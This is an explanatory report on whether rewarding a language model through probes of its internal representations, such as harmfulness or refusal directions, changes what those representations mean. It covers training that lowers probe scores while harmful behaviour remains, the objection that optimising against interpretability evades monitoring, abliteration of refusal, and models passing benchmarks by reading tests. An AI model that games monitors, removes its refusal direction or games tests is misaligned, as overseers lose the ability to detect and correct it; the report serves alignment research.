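# Does tying reward to a model's internal representations change what they mean?

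## Features, probes and rewards that read them

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. They have found that networks often carry information about abstract concepts, such as whether a request is harmful or a claim is true, in a form that a very simple classifier can detect. At first they used these classifiers mostly to monitor models or to find places to intervene while a model ran. More recently they have used the classifier's output during training to raise or lower the model's reward. But training changes the network, and the classifier was fitted to the network as it was before. Afterwards, the concept may be represented in a different place, or the old location may represent something slightly different.

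### Concepts as directions

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has its own list of numbers, often several thousand, called activations. A list of *d* numbers can be pictured as a point in a space of *d* dimensions. A representation is the pattern of activations the network uses to carry information about something.

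Many concepts correspond, at least roughly, to directions in this space. For example, as a request becomes more harmful, the point tends to shift in a particular direction, which is a concept direction for harmfulness. This picture is a simplification. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites recent evidence that some concepts have several dimensions or a curved shape, though a straight direction can often still detect them.

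The easiest way to find a harmfulness direction is to subtract averages. Collect harmful and harmless prompts, run both sets through the model, record the activations at one layer, and compute

*v* = (average activation on harmful prompts) − (average activation on harmless prompts),

usually rescaled to length one. This is the difference of means. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) each set held 450 prompts, and the activations came from the last token of each prompt.

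A linear probe is another way to find a direction. It is a classifier that gives each activation *z* the score *g(z)* = ⟨*z*, *v*⟩ + *b*. The dot product ⟨*z*, *v*⟩, which is the sum of the products of matching entries, measures how far *z* lies along the direction *v*, and *b* sets the threshold. Researchers fit *v* and *b* to labelled examples so that harmful ones score above zero and harmless ones below. They often evaluate the probe by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random harmful example above a random harmless one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for a perfect detector.

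A probe and the difference of means can give different directions even on clean data. Suppose a model has two activations. The first equals the harmfulness of the text plus some noise, and the second is the same noise by itself. Harmfulness shifts only the first activation, so the difference of means points along the first axis. The best probe subtracts the second activation from the first to cancel the noise, so it points diagonally. The probe detects harmful text better, but the difference of means better describes how harmfulness changes the activations. Fel and colleagues also draw this distinction, and in one of their settings the difference of means worked better as a training target.

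Both methods need someone to name the concept in advance, but a sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Fel and colleagues trained one on a chest X-ray model with 12,288 dictionary entries, of which it used 64 at a time. A person, or now often a language model, then looks at the inputs that activate an entry and labels it, for example "chest drain" or, in a chatbot, "harmful request". A "feature" is any learned, reusable component that tracks a concept, whether it is a direction or an autoencoder unit.

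A direction's label is an interpretation and can be wrong. The 450-against-450 subtraction compares harmful prompts with harmless ones, but its result is called the "refusal direction". *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that at the user's last word, harmful requests cluster together whether or not the model goes on to refuse them. A chat prompt has a few formatting markers after that word, and at the final marker, requests cluster by whether the model will refuse. The same subtraction therefore yields a harmfulness direction at the user's last word and a refusal direction a few tokens later. The paper also found that the harmfulness direction can vary between categories of risk, so the label "harmfulness" covers a family of related directions.

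### How training changes a network

A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers that turn one layer's activations into the next. Training starts from a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs fall short of a target. Backpropagation computes whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss. Gradient descent then nudges each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and these two steps repeat many thousands of times. Training of this kind does not distinguish between internal features that lower the loss equally well.

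Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on narrower material, such as a few thousand polite refusals of harmful requests. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the model's starting point. To make a model less harmful, developers would pair a safe, preferred answer with a dangerous, rejected one.

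In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and the update makes high-reward answers more likely. Trainers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model's probabilities, so that the model keeps its other abilities. The common methods, called policy-gradient methods, never backpropagate through the reward; it only scales how much the update raises or lowers the probability of each sampled answer. According to *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026), a review of the debate over training on model internals, this is true of all the reinforcement learning in wide use on language models.

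### What people do with a harmfulness direction

The most important use of the direction for this report is to compute a feature reward, which scores a model's outputs during training. The model answers a prompt, a reader (the model itself or another network) processes the answer, and the direction gives each token a harmfulness score. The trainer then subtracts a multiple of the total score from the answer's other reward, or bases the whole reward on the score.

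The effect of training on a probe's score depends on whether gradients flow through the score. A detached score works like any other reward and changes only which answers become likely. An attached score passes gradients into the activations it is computed from, so training can also lower the score of the same text by changing how the model encodes it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (Libon et al., 2026) uses an attached score. Its loss for each token is max(0, 1 + *g(z)*), where *g(z)* is the probe's score and a positive value marks harm. The loss is zero when the score is −1 or lower, so it pushes activations to the safe side of the probe's boundary, with some margin, but doesn't determine where on that side they end up.

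The trainer must also decide whether to freeze the probe or refit it as the model changes. Another option is a frozen reader, which is a fixed copy of the starting model that reads the trained model's text. The score is computed from the copy's activations, so changes in the trained model's encoding cannot alter the score of a given text, although training can still change the text to raise the score.

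A direction can also guide an edit to the weights. If *W* is a weight matrix whose output feeds the layer in question and *v* has length one, replacing *W* with *W* − *v*(*v*ᵀ*W*) removes the component of that output along *v*. Practitioners do this with the refusal direction and call it abliteration. Libon and colleagues began some of their experiments from an abliterated version of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which tries to answer a request for bomb-making instructions that the original declines. Knowledge editing, which has a narrower aim, changes weights so that the model gives a new answer about a single fact.

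Steering adds a multiple of *v* to the activations while the model runs, without changing the weights. Zhao and colleagues used it to check their labels. They appended the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" to a harmless instruction. Steering along the harmfulness direction switched the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No", even though this makes a model refuse ordinary requests. This is stronger evidence than clustering because it shows that the harmfulness direction affects a judgement about harm as well as correlating with harm.

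### The case for rewarding a feature

Training on a model's outputs does not determine how the model produces them, a problem called underspecification. Fel and colleagues give the example of two models that pass the same programming benchmark, one by solving the task and the other by reading the tests that grade it. Both may earn the same reward, so the reward does not favour the first. For harmfulness, Libon and colleagues worry that a capable model could learn to produce answers that look safe during training without acquiring the intended behaviour. They hope that an objective on the model's internals would make this harder.

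Some requirements concern what happens inside a model. Fel and colleagues separate expression, meaning how strongly a concept appears in activations or outputs, from reliance, meaning how much a decision depends on it. An outside judge can see that a résumé mentions the applicant's gender, but only the screening model's computation shows whether its score depends on that. A model may also need to rely on a concept without expressing it in its answers, as when it has to rely on recognising harm to refuse harmful requests. Neel Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, adds the question of whether a model behaved well only because it detected that someone was watching.

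Cost is a more practical reason. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, wanted to train a model to correct its own false statements. Checking a long factual answer means extracting each claim and searching the web for it, and reinforcement learning needs a huge number of these checks. They paid for the checks once, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader, and trained probes on the original model's activations to predict the grades. The probes then served as the reward, at about one ninetieth of the grader's cost per correction. If the model already represents whether a claim is well founded, a probe can learn to detect this from relatively few labels. They also argue that a large reward model can fit the same labels in many ways, some of them badly wrong on new cases, while a small probe on existing features has fewer ways to fail like this.

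The broadest case comes from Goodfire, the company behind both this work and that of Fel and colleagues. Thomas McGrath, one of its founders, set it out in early 2026 in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. Developers today train a model, evaluate it, adjust the data or the objective and train again, which McGrath compares to steering a bus by a fogged-up rear-view mirror. McGrath proposes looking at what each piece of data would teach the model and then choosing what to keep. One example is a text that solves arithmetic problems in the voice of a pirate. For each autoencoder feature, McGrath measures how far the gradient points along the feature's direction and weights the result by how active the feature is. This picks out features for mathematics and pirate speech, along with some for encouraging language and for phrases that begin with "So". Ordinary training can't keep some of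 these changes and leave out the others.

McGrath reports that deleting the pirate part of the gradient fails, because training finds another way to express the same thing. Goodfire therefore advises "not fighting backprop", which means giving the training process an acceptable way to lower the loss instead of blocking the only one it has. McGrath includes feature rewards computed on a frozen reader among the methods that do this. The evidence was thin at the time, resting largely on Goodfire's own hallucination work, which was not yet published. McGrath also describes what may be the hardest problem for the whole programme, that the meaning of a model's components drifts during training and the tools for reading them go out of date.

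### Goodhart's law and Yudkowsky's objection

The standard objection has two classic forms. The older is Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. A harmfulness probe works because harmful text and high scores go together in its training examples. A model can lower the score by writing less harmful text or by writing harmful text that no longer scores high, and the score alone doesn't show which happened. Libon and colleagues apply the law to their own frozen probes, whose scores fell while much of the harmful behaviour remained.

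Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the argument its AI-specific form in 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky argued that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts selects partly for more aligned thoughts and partly for unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect, so that "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." The same list complains that training reaches only observable outer behaviour and that nobody has a general way to put particular properties inside a system. If both points hold, developers can't rely on output training to shape a model's internals, and training on the internals makes them harder to monitor. In 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, turned the objection into a rule that developers should train only on a model's final output,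 never on the technique that reveals how the model produced it. Mowshowitz called breaking this rule "the most forbidden technique".

Goodhart's law applies to rewards on outputs as well as rewards on internals because, as Nanda points out, all training optimises some proxy for the behaviour people want. Internals differ in that they also serve as an independent check on whether a model is behaving well for bad reasons. McGrath suggests training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another, but concedes that the most successful tools so far share assumptions about how models represent things, which limits how independent the second set can be.

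Yudkowsky also uses "partly" for both effects in his argument and doesn't say how large each one is. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026), an online essay, bases a reply on this omission. Suppose an accurate probe flags 16 of 32 sampled answers as cheating. Very few of the other 16 passed because the probe failed, so a detached reward mostly reinforces honest work. With an attached score, the easiest change is to rotate the activations slightly, and the method fails. The reply is sound for the start of training. It is weaker where cheating also increases the task reward, because an undetected cheat gets that reward without the penalty and can become more common even if it is rare at first. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, accepts the objection for straightforward training of language models and looks for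 an exception in designs closer to the brain. Experiments are still needed to measure the size of each effect.

### Still readable, and still the same concept?

The debate has mostly been about whether people can still read a concept from a model after training against it. If a fresh probe, fitted to the trained model, separates harmful from harmless text almost perfectly, the information is still there. But the feature that supplied the reward may no longer mean what it did. The old direction might now track a preachy tone or the presence of a refusal, while a different direction tracks harmfulness.

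Good scores on familiar examples don't show what a probe detects. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a study of probes for truth, a frozen probe and a refitted one both scored a perfect 1.000 on familiar trials. On trials where the model faced a rival, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. The two probes were detecting different things, and only trials where those things differed could reveal it.

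A direction can also move without breaking the probe that reads it. Fel and colleagues saw a harmfulness direction turn by about 50 degrees in one model while the original probe kept nearly all of its accuracy. Geometry helps explain this, since a shift at 50 degrees to the old direction still has about 64 percent of its length along that direction. So a changed direction is weak evidence that the meaning changed, and a working probe is weak evidence that it stayed the same.

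Which question matters more depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to catch harmful answers can still do so if the concept has moved, provided a new probe finds it. But attaching reward to a model's own concept of harm, in the hope of making it care about avoiding harm, requires that concept to keep its meaning as the model trains on that reward. Both questions apply to each intervention below, and the second needs separate tests.

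## What counts as a change of meaning

Someone who labels a direction "harmfulness" may be referring to the inputs that activate it, the behaviour it produces, its place among the model's other concepts, or the unfamiliar cases it would pick out. These usually agree, so one label covers all four. Training can make them disagree, and then whether the direction still means harmfulness depends on which of them the label refers to.

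### Four senses and their tests

The inputs that activate a feature are the easiest to check. Researchers can run the same labelled prompts through the model before and after training and compare the feature's scores. If the feature used to respond to requests for bomb-making instructions and now responds to apologies, the inputs that activate it have changed.

To find out what a feature causes, researchers have to add its direction to the activations, or remove it, and see how the output changes. In the steering test by Zhao and colleagues, for example, the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer about whether a prompt could cause harm. If the test were repeated after training, it might show that the direction no longer affects this answer, even though harmful prompts activate it as strongly as before.

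Fel and colleagues found a large mismatch between what activated a direction for sycophancy, here meaning giving in when a user objects to an answer, and what steering along it did. They computed the direction as the difference of means between replies that gave in and replies that held firm. Steering along it moved the share of answers the model changed under pressure anywhere between 0 and 90 percent. But the tokens that activated it most looked much like those for a random direction, and a language model asked to label them mostly described formatting and sentence boundaries. Single tokens may be the wrong unit here, since a closely related direction, averaged over whole replies, separated replies that gave in from those that held firm almost perfectly, but the top tokens alone would not have revealed the direction's effect.

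A concept also has relations to other concepts. Harmfulness should lie near danger and farther from rudeness, and a request to put a chemical in someone's drink should get a higher harm score when the model is told the chemical is poisonous. These relations can be tested by comparing the angles between concept directions before and after training, or by steering along one concept and checking whether the scores of the others move as they used to. For example, training on refusals might merge the harmfulness direction with the refusal direction. Most of the usual triggers and effects could survive, but the model would have trouble representing a request that involves harm but should still be answered, such as a call to a poison hotline.

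To test what a feature picks out in unfamiliar cases, researchers need inputs that separate things that always appeared together in the training data. Fel and colleagues used a version of Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds. In their 2,066 training images, every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land, so the labels could be predicted from either the bird or the background. They tested with each bird shown on both backgrounds. An ordinary classifier scored 51.6 percent on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Its "waterbird" feature had partly been a "water" feature all along, which no test on images like the training ones could have revealed.

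### Indicators, functions and reward

Informational accounts in philosophy hold that a physical state, such as a pattern of firing neurons, is about whatever it reliably indicates. Smoke from a window raises the probability that there is a fire in the house, and a certain pattern of firing raises the probability that a vertical edge is in view. The first test above corresponds to this account, and a probe's accuracy measures how reliably a state indicates something.

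Every state indicates many things at once. Shea (2018) points out in *Representation in Cognitive Science* that an object is always more likely to be "an eagle or a crow" than to be an eagle, so probability alone can't single out "eagle" as the meaning. The strongest correlation doesn't settle the meaning either, since an animal may rely on a weak sign of a predator when its life is at stake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Jerry Fodor gave this problem its best-known form in 1984. If both dogs and blows to the head cause a certain thought, why does the thought mean "dog" and not "dog or blow to the head"? The same problem arises for a direction in a model's representations that responds to harmful requests and to crime novels. It might mean "harm" and respond to the novels by mistake, or it might mean "harm or crime fiction" and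 respond to both correctly. Without a way to decide between such meanings, nobody can tell whether a feature that starts responding to apologies has changed its meaning or is just wrong more often.

Fred Dretske's answer, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), was that a state becomes a representation when learning gives it the function of indicating something. In his central example, as the philosopher Stich retells it, a rat sits in a box where pressing a bar produces food only while a light is on. A state in the rat's visual system, C, already indicates that the light is on, but at first it plays no part in bar-pressing. The food reward leads C to cause bar-pressing *because* C indicates that the light is on. C then has the function of indicating the light, which for Dretske makes it a representation, even a simple kind of belief, so its occurrence when the light is off now counts as an error.

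On Dretske's account, reward helps determine meaning. A model may have a feature that indicates harmful text but has little effect on the model's behavior. If reinforcement learning then rewards refusals of harmful requests, and the feature comes to control refusal because it indicates harm, training has given the feature a function it lacked before, which strengthens the case that the feature means harmfulness.

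The food in the rat's box depended on the light, which was outside the rat, but a feature reward can depend on the model's own internal state. If the experimenter had wired the food dispenser to C itself, any way of getting into state C would have produced food, with or without the light. The history of reward would then no longer favour "the light is on" over "C is active". Training a model on its own probe score comes close to this. With a frozen reader, the reward depends on something outside the trained model, namely text that the reader scores as harmless. The function is then tied to what the reader scores as harmless, including its mistakes.

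Shea develops the function-based view in more detail. A system has what Shea calls a task function when it produces some outcome robustly, from many starting points and despite disturbances, and when evolution, learning from feedback, the organism's own survival or deliberate design explains why it does so. An internal state represents a condition if the correlation between them directly explains how the system achieves that outcome. Shea's toy example is a robot that moves along a line and stops at a charging point. One register tracks the robot's position, another holds the target, and the difference between them drives the wheels. The first register represents the position correctly when the robot reaches the charging point, and misrepresents it when noise in that register makes the robot stop short.

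The sources of function can conflict. On Shea's account, a rat that presses a lever for electrical stimulation of its brain's reward centres acquires a real task function through learning, even though the behaviour does nothing for its survival and is bad for its reproduction. Similarly, designers may intend a harmfulness feature to detect harm, but training on a flawed reward may stabilise it as a detector of certain keywords.

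The main objection to any account of this kind is that it makes meaning depend on history. Philosophers illustrate it with Swampman, an exact physical copy of a person that lightning assembles by chance in a swamp. Swampman walks and talks like the original, yet on a historical account its brain states represent nothing at first. The equivalent for neural networks would be two networks with identical weights, one produced by training and the other by a random number generator. They would give the same answer to every prompt, so it seems odd that only one would have a concept of harm.

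Shea accepts this consequence for simple systems and defends it. Suppose two machines are assembled by chance. Catcher reliably catches moving objects, and Misser reliably grazes them with the edge of its hand. Without a history, nothing makes catching a success and grazing a failure, so a small fault that turned Catcher into Misser would not count as a malfunction. A little learning from feedback would be enough to set a standard. Shea's reply is convincing about error, but Shea also concedes that function does not help predict what a network will do next, because networks with identical weights behave identically whatever their past. A developer who worries about behaviour after deployment therefore still needs the tests of triggers and effects. History matters for deciding whether a new response is a mistake or a change of meaning.

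Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns these ideas into tests for language models by giving three criteria for saying that activations represent a property.

- Information: the activations carry information about the property. A probe that predicts the property well on new examples establishes this.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform its task. To test this, change the activations so that no plausible probe can read the property, leave everything else in them alone, and see whether performance gets worse.
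- Misrepresentation: the activations can be wrong about the property. When the model makes an error, shift the activations towards the true value and see whether the output improves.

In Harding's example, a model wrongly classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suspects that the model represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, moving the activations towards "noun" should correct the error.

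Harding ties all of this to a particular task, so the same activations may represent a property for one task and not for another. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this makes claims about representation less general and so less useful as explanations. It also rejects the misrepresentation criterion, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still support reliable success. For example, an over-sensitive harm detector might keep a model safe even if most of its detections are wrong. Task dependence is less of a drawback when comparing a model before and after training, as long as both tests use the same task. Otherwise a feature could seem to lose its meaning only because the task changed.

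### Five levels of monitoring

Most experiments on trained models measure only Harding's first criterion. Fel and colleagues sort these measurements into five levels by how much of the original probe the researcher has to change to detect the concept again.

| Level | Monitor | What may differ from the original | What success shows about harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original probe | Nothing | Harm still shifts the activations in a way the old probe can read |
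| 2 | Refitted linear probe | Direction | Some direction in the same layer separates harmful from harmless text |
| 3 | Refitted nonlinear probe | Direction and type of probe | The layer holds the distinction, perhaps in a form no single direction captures |
| 4 | Another layer | Direction, type of probe and layer | The distinction is readable elsewhere in the trained model |
| 5 | Another model | Everything | A separate model can detect harm in the input or output |

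The third level is needed because a model can still represent a concept that doesn't shift the average activation. For example, harmful text might make two activations both positive or both negative, while harmless text gives them opposite signs, with each combination equally common within its group. Both activations then average zero in both groups, and a linear probe does no better than guessing. A nonlinear probe can multiply the two activations and check the sign of the product. Success at the fifth level, for example with a separate classifier that reads the finished answers, is not evidence about the trained model's own representations.

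Failure at level 1 followed by success at level 2 usually means that the concept has moved to another direction, which is one of several ways training can defeat a probe. But a direction can also turn a long way without causing a failure at level 1. Suppose a layer has two activations, and before training, harmfulness shifts them by (1, 0). A probe that reads only the first activation works well. After training, the shift is (1, 1.2), so the direction has turned by arctan(1.2), or about 50 degrees. The old probe still works because the gap between harmful and harmless text in the first activation is still 1.

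The probe's accuracy also depends on how much the activations vary for other reasons. If each activation has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the old probe has an AUROC of 0.92 both before and after training. A refitted probe can use both activations and reaches 0.99. The old probe's AUROC stays the same because the shift grew longer as it turned. If the shift had turned by the same angle but kept its length of 1, the gap on the first activation would have shrunk to 0.64 and the old probe's AUROC would have fallen to 0.82.

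Whether the meaning has changed in this example depends on what the second activation does. If no later layer uses it, the rotation has no consequences. If later layers use it to set the tone, harmful prompts now produce moralising responses. In that case, the concept's effects and its relations to other concepts have changed, but the original probe does not detect this.

A probe can also fail when the meanings of a model's concepts haven't changed. In principle, training could rotate every direction in a layer by 90 degrees and adjust the next layer's weights to match. The model would give the same outputs as before, and its concepts would keep the same triggers, effects and relations. But the old probe would fail, because the direction it reads would now represent something else.

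### What a refitted probe leaves open

Researchers train a new probe on labelled examples, so it may learn the concept from the labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked how much of a probe's accuracy comes from this. They trained probes on representations from ELMo, an early language model, to identify each word's part of speech. They also created a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels at random. A probe can learn these random labels only by memorising the label for each word.

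A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on parts of speech and 71.2 percent on the control task. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3 and 92.8. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network, although both were about equally accurate on parts of speech. Selectivity can also rank layers differently than accuracy does. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second, 97.2 against 96.6, but the second was more selective, at 31.4 against 26.0. The first layer probably made it easier to recognise individual words, which helps with memorising. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, explains that when selectivity is low, researchers can't tell whether the probe has picked up something irrelevant to the task.

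*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need baselines but argues that the random labels in control tasks make an unnatural one. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. A better control preserves the shortcut that a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses such a control for probes that predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control probes were therefore trained on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on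 Qwen 2.5 7B. A study of harmfulness could similarly shuffle labels within each topic to check that a refitted probe detects more than talk of weapons and drugs.

Even with a perfect control, a probe can detect information that the model can't easily use. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, observe that a maths question with one right answer already contains, in the information-theoretic sense, everything needed to determine that answer, even for a model that can't do the sum. Likewise, a layer that preserves the words of a request preserves whatever makes it harmful, and a strong enough probe with enough labels could learn to detect it. What matters is how easily the model can use the information, which Mao and colleagues suggest measuring by training the model further. Two checkpoints of one model both scored 3.5 percent on synthetic arithmetic, but after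 further training with the same rewards for correct answers, one reached 8.5 percent in its best run and the other reached 55 percent.

A model may also ignore a concept that is easy to read from its activations. On Waterbirds, Fel and colleagues trained some classifiers that no longer depended on the background, although the original probe could still detect it in their activations. Only an intervention, like the one in Harding's second criterion, can show that a model ignores a concept, and it is hard to intervene without changing anything else. Harding imagines a model that correctly prefers "waves" to "wave" when completing "The man with the children … at us". A researcher removes the information about which nouns are singular, and the preference disappears. This doesn't prove that the model was using that information, because the edit may also have disrupted its analysis of the sentence,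 so that it no longer identifies "man" as the subject. Harding therefore requires that probes for other properties give nearly the same readings after the edit. Nobody can check every other property, so in practice the evidence that a model uses a concept is a matter of degree.

### Directions for detecting and for intervening

Interventions also need the right direction, which is often different from the direction of the best probe. In the earlier example with activations *h* + *n* and *n*, where *h* is harmfulness and *n* is noise, the best probe points along (1, −1), while harmfulness moves the activations along (1, 0). Fel and colleagues call these directions the filter and the pattern, following work on brain imaging. In general, the filter is proportional to Σ⁻¹*v*, where *v* is the pattern and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which describes how they vary together. The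 filter and the pattern point the same way when the activations vary equally in all directions.

Suppose someone tries to delete harmfulness by removing the component along the probe's direction. Both activations become *h*/2 + *n*. The old probe outputs zero on every input, but half of the harmfulness signal remains, and a new probe can find it. Removing the component along (1, 0) instead leaves only *n*, which contains no harmfulness signal. The same problem arises when a trainer tries to make a later layer ignore harmfulness by giving the probe's direction no weight. A layer that adds the two activations gives no weight to the direction (1, −1), but its output is *h* + 2*n*, which still contains the full harmfulness signal.

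Fel and colleagues measured how much accuracy a classifier loses on Waterbirds when the wrong direction is penalised. They kept the image features fixed and penalised the classifier for using the background along different directions. Accuracy on the worst group was about 90 percent with the difference of means, about 80 percent with the direction of a standard probe fitted to the same examples, and only 61 to 63 percent with the direction that best predicted the background. They suggest that the best predictor lies along directions in which the activations hardly vary, so the penalty leaves the classifier free to use directions in which they vary more. Sparse autoencoders contain both kinds of direction. The encoder, which computes how active a feature is, works as a filter, and the decoder, which writes the feature back into the activations, works as a pattern.

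A detached score in a feature reward only has to rank finished answers, so it only needs to detect the feature accurately. An attached score also pushes the activations along the probe's direction. In the two-activation example, reducing the harm score this way lowers the first activation and raises the second by the same amount. Half of the drop in the score comes from the second activation, which never carried information about harm.

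## How far ordinary fine-tuning moves representations

If a harmfulness direction turns by 30 degrees while a developer penalises its score, the penalty may be the cause, but other training of the same length might have turned it too. To tell, researchers need to know how much features change when nobody targets them. Most of the evidence comes from comparing a base model, which has only learned to predict text, with a chat or reasoning model fine-tuned from it.

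### Old probes on new models

The simplest comparison is to fit a probe to the base model and apply it unchanged to the model's successor. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, did this with probes for harmful requests on four base models from the Qwen and Llama families. Each had two successors, the developer's own chat model and a distilled model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on 800,000 samples prepared with its stronger reasoning model, R1. The test prompts included pairs such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?", so alarming words alone didn't show which requests were harmful.

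The difference between the mean representations of unsafe and safe prompts rotated by 31 to 35 degrees under distillation and by 17 to 34 degrees under chat training, but the old probes' AUROC fell by at most 0.011 and sometimes rose slightly. In the distilled models, the probes kept 88 to 98 percent of the available separation, more than the 82 to 86 percent expected from the rotation alone, probably because part of the rotation was in directions that don't affect the probes' scores.

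Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How". Distillation turned them by similar amounts, so a turn of 30 to 35 degrees is normal for these models under distillation and not specific to harmfulness. The 50-degree turn that Fel and colleagues saw in one model is larger, but the models and training methods differ too much for a close comparison. Tsatsos rescaled each activation before comparing directions because a few activations have very large values and would otherwise dominate the angle.

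The prompts that triggered the probes changed somewhat after distillation. On a second set of prompts, the base models' probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of harmless requests that sounded dangerous when applied to the base models, and 38 to 68 percent when applied to the distilled models. AUROC measures only how a probe ranks prompts, so it can stay the same even if every score rises and more prompts cross the threshold. Tsatsos did not test the direction's causal effects, which may have changed more than the prompts that activate it.

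Preference training needs a different control. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) used DPO to make models less sycophantic, and included a control run with shuffled preferences and the same number of updates. If a probe fails after the real training but not after the control run, the preferences caused the failure, rather than training in general.

### Shared dictionaries of features

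Sparse autoencoders allow a similar comparison across thousands of features. Researchers train one on the base model, use it to reconstruct the chat model's activations, and run the rest of the chat model on the reconstruction. If the chat model still predicts text well, the base model's features cover most of what it uses. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, found that autoencoders often transfer in this way. On Mistral 7B, the base model's autoencoder preserved 98.85 percent of the chat model's predictive performance, against 99.01 percent for an autoencoder trained on the chat model itself. Transfer failed on the first version of Google's Gemma 2B. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words, and found that transfer broke down only at the deepest layer.

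A good reconstruction shows that the new model still uses the old directions, but those directions may respond to different inputs. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) compared base and chat versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. Features from the base models stayed relevant in the chat models, but their activation patterns changed, so they were responding to different inputs. The researchers conclude that tracking how existing features drift may explain more than searching for new ones.

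A crosscoder goes further by learning one dictionary on both models at once. For each input it computes a single activation *f* per feature, and for each feature it learns two vectors, *d*(base) and *d*(chat). It reconstructs the base model's activations by adding up *f* × *d*(base) over all features, and the chat model's by adding up *f* × *d*(chat). If one of a feature's two vectors has almost no length, the feature seems to belong only to the other model. The usual measure is

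½ × (1 + (‖*d*(chat)‖ − ‖*d*(base)‖) / max(‖*d*(chat)‖, ‖*d*(base)‖)),

which is 1 for a feature found only in the chat model, 0 for one found only in the base model, and 0.5 for one that is equally strong in both.

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues showed that the original training method exaggerates how many features are new. It penalises the lengths of the vectors to keep few features active at a time. Suppose a concept's vector should have length 1.0 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, and the penalty shortens each by 0.4. The chat vector shrinks to 0.6 and the base vector to zero. The measure rises from 0.85 to 1, so a concept present in both models appears unique to the chat model. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

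The other error, latent decoupling, occurs when the dictionary represents one concept in two ways. For example, it might use a single "request for a weapon" feature for the chat model and a combination of "weapon" and "how-to question" features for the base model. The penalty is the same for both, so the single feature looks new in the chat model.

To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues took each supposedly new feature and calculated how much of it would best fit the base model's activations. On Gemma 2 2B, the original method produced 3,176 chat-only features, most of which failed this test. They then dropped the penalty on length and kept only a fixed number of the most active features in each batch. With this change, most of the chat-only features were in fact specific to the chat model. One responded to requests for harmful instructions and another to false statements by the user.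 About 40 percent were active mainly on the formatting markers between the user's words and the model's answer, where Zhao and colleagues had found the refusal direction.

They then checked whether these features affected behaviour by adding them to the base model's activations and running the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Over the first few words of an answer, the half of the features that looked most chat-specific closed 50 percent of the gap to the chat model's predictions, compared with 6 percent for the other half.

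Even the corrected crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now activates on new inputs, because it computes only one activation per feature for both models. This is a serious limitation for questions about meaning. According to *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), standard crosscoders are also not sensitive enough to recover the subtle shifts that narrow fine-tuning produces.

### Reuse, and what has changed since

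Studies from 2023 and 2024 led to the view that fine-tuning mostly reuses what a model already has. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023) studied fine-tuning on tasks whose correct procedure they knew. Fine-tuning rarely altered the model's underlying abilities. It usually added a small "wrapper" that made an ability seem to have changed or disappeared, and further training on a related task restored the ability within a few steps. They warned that developers could accidentally remove a model's safety wrapper while fine-tuning it for something else.

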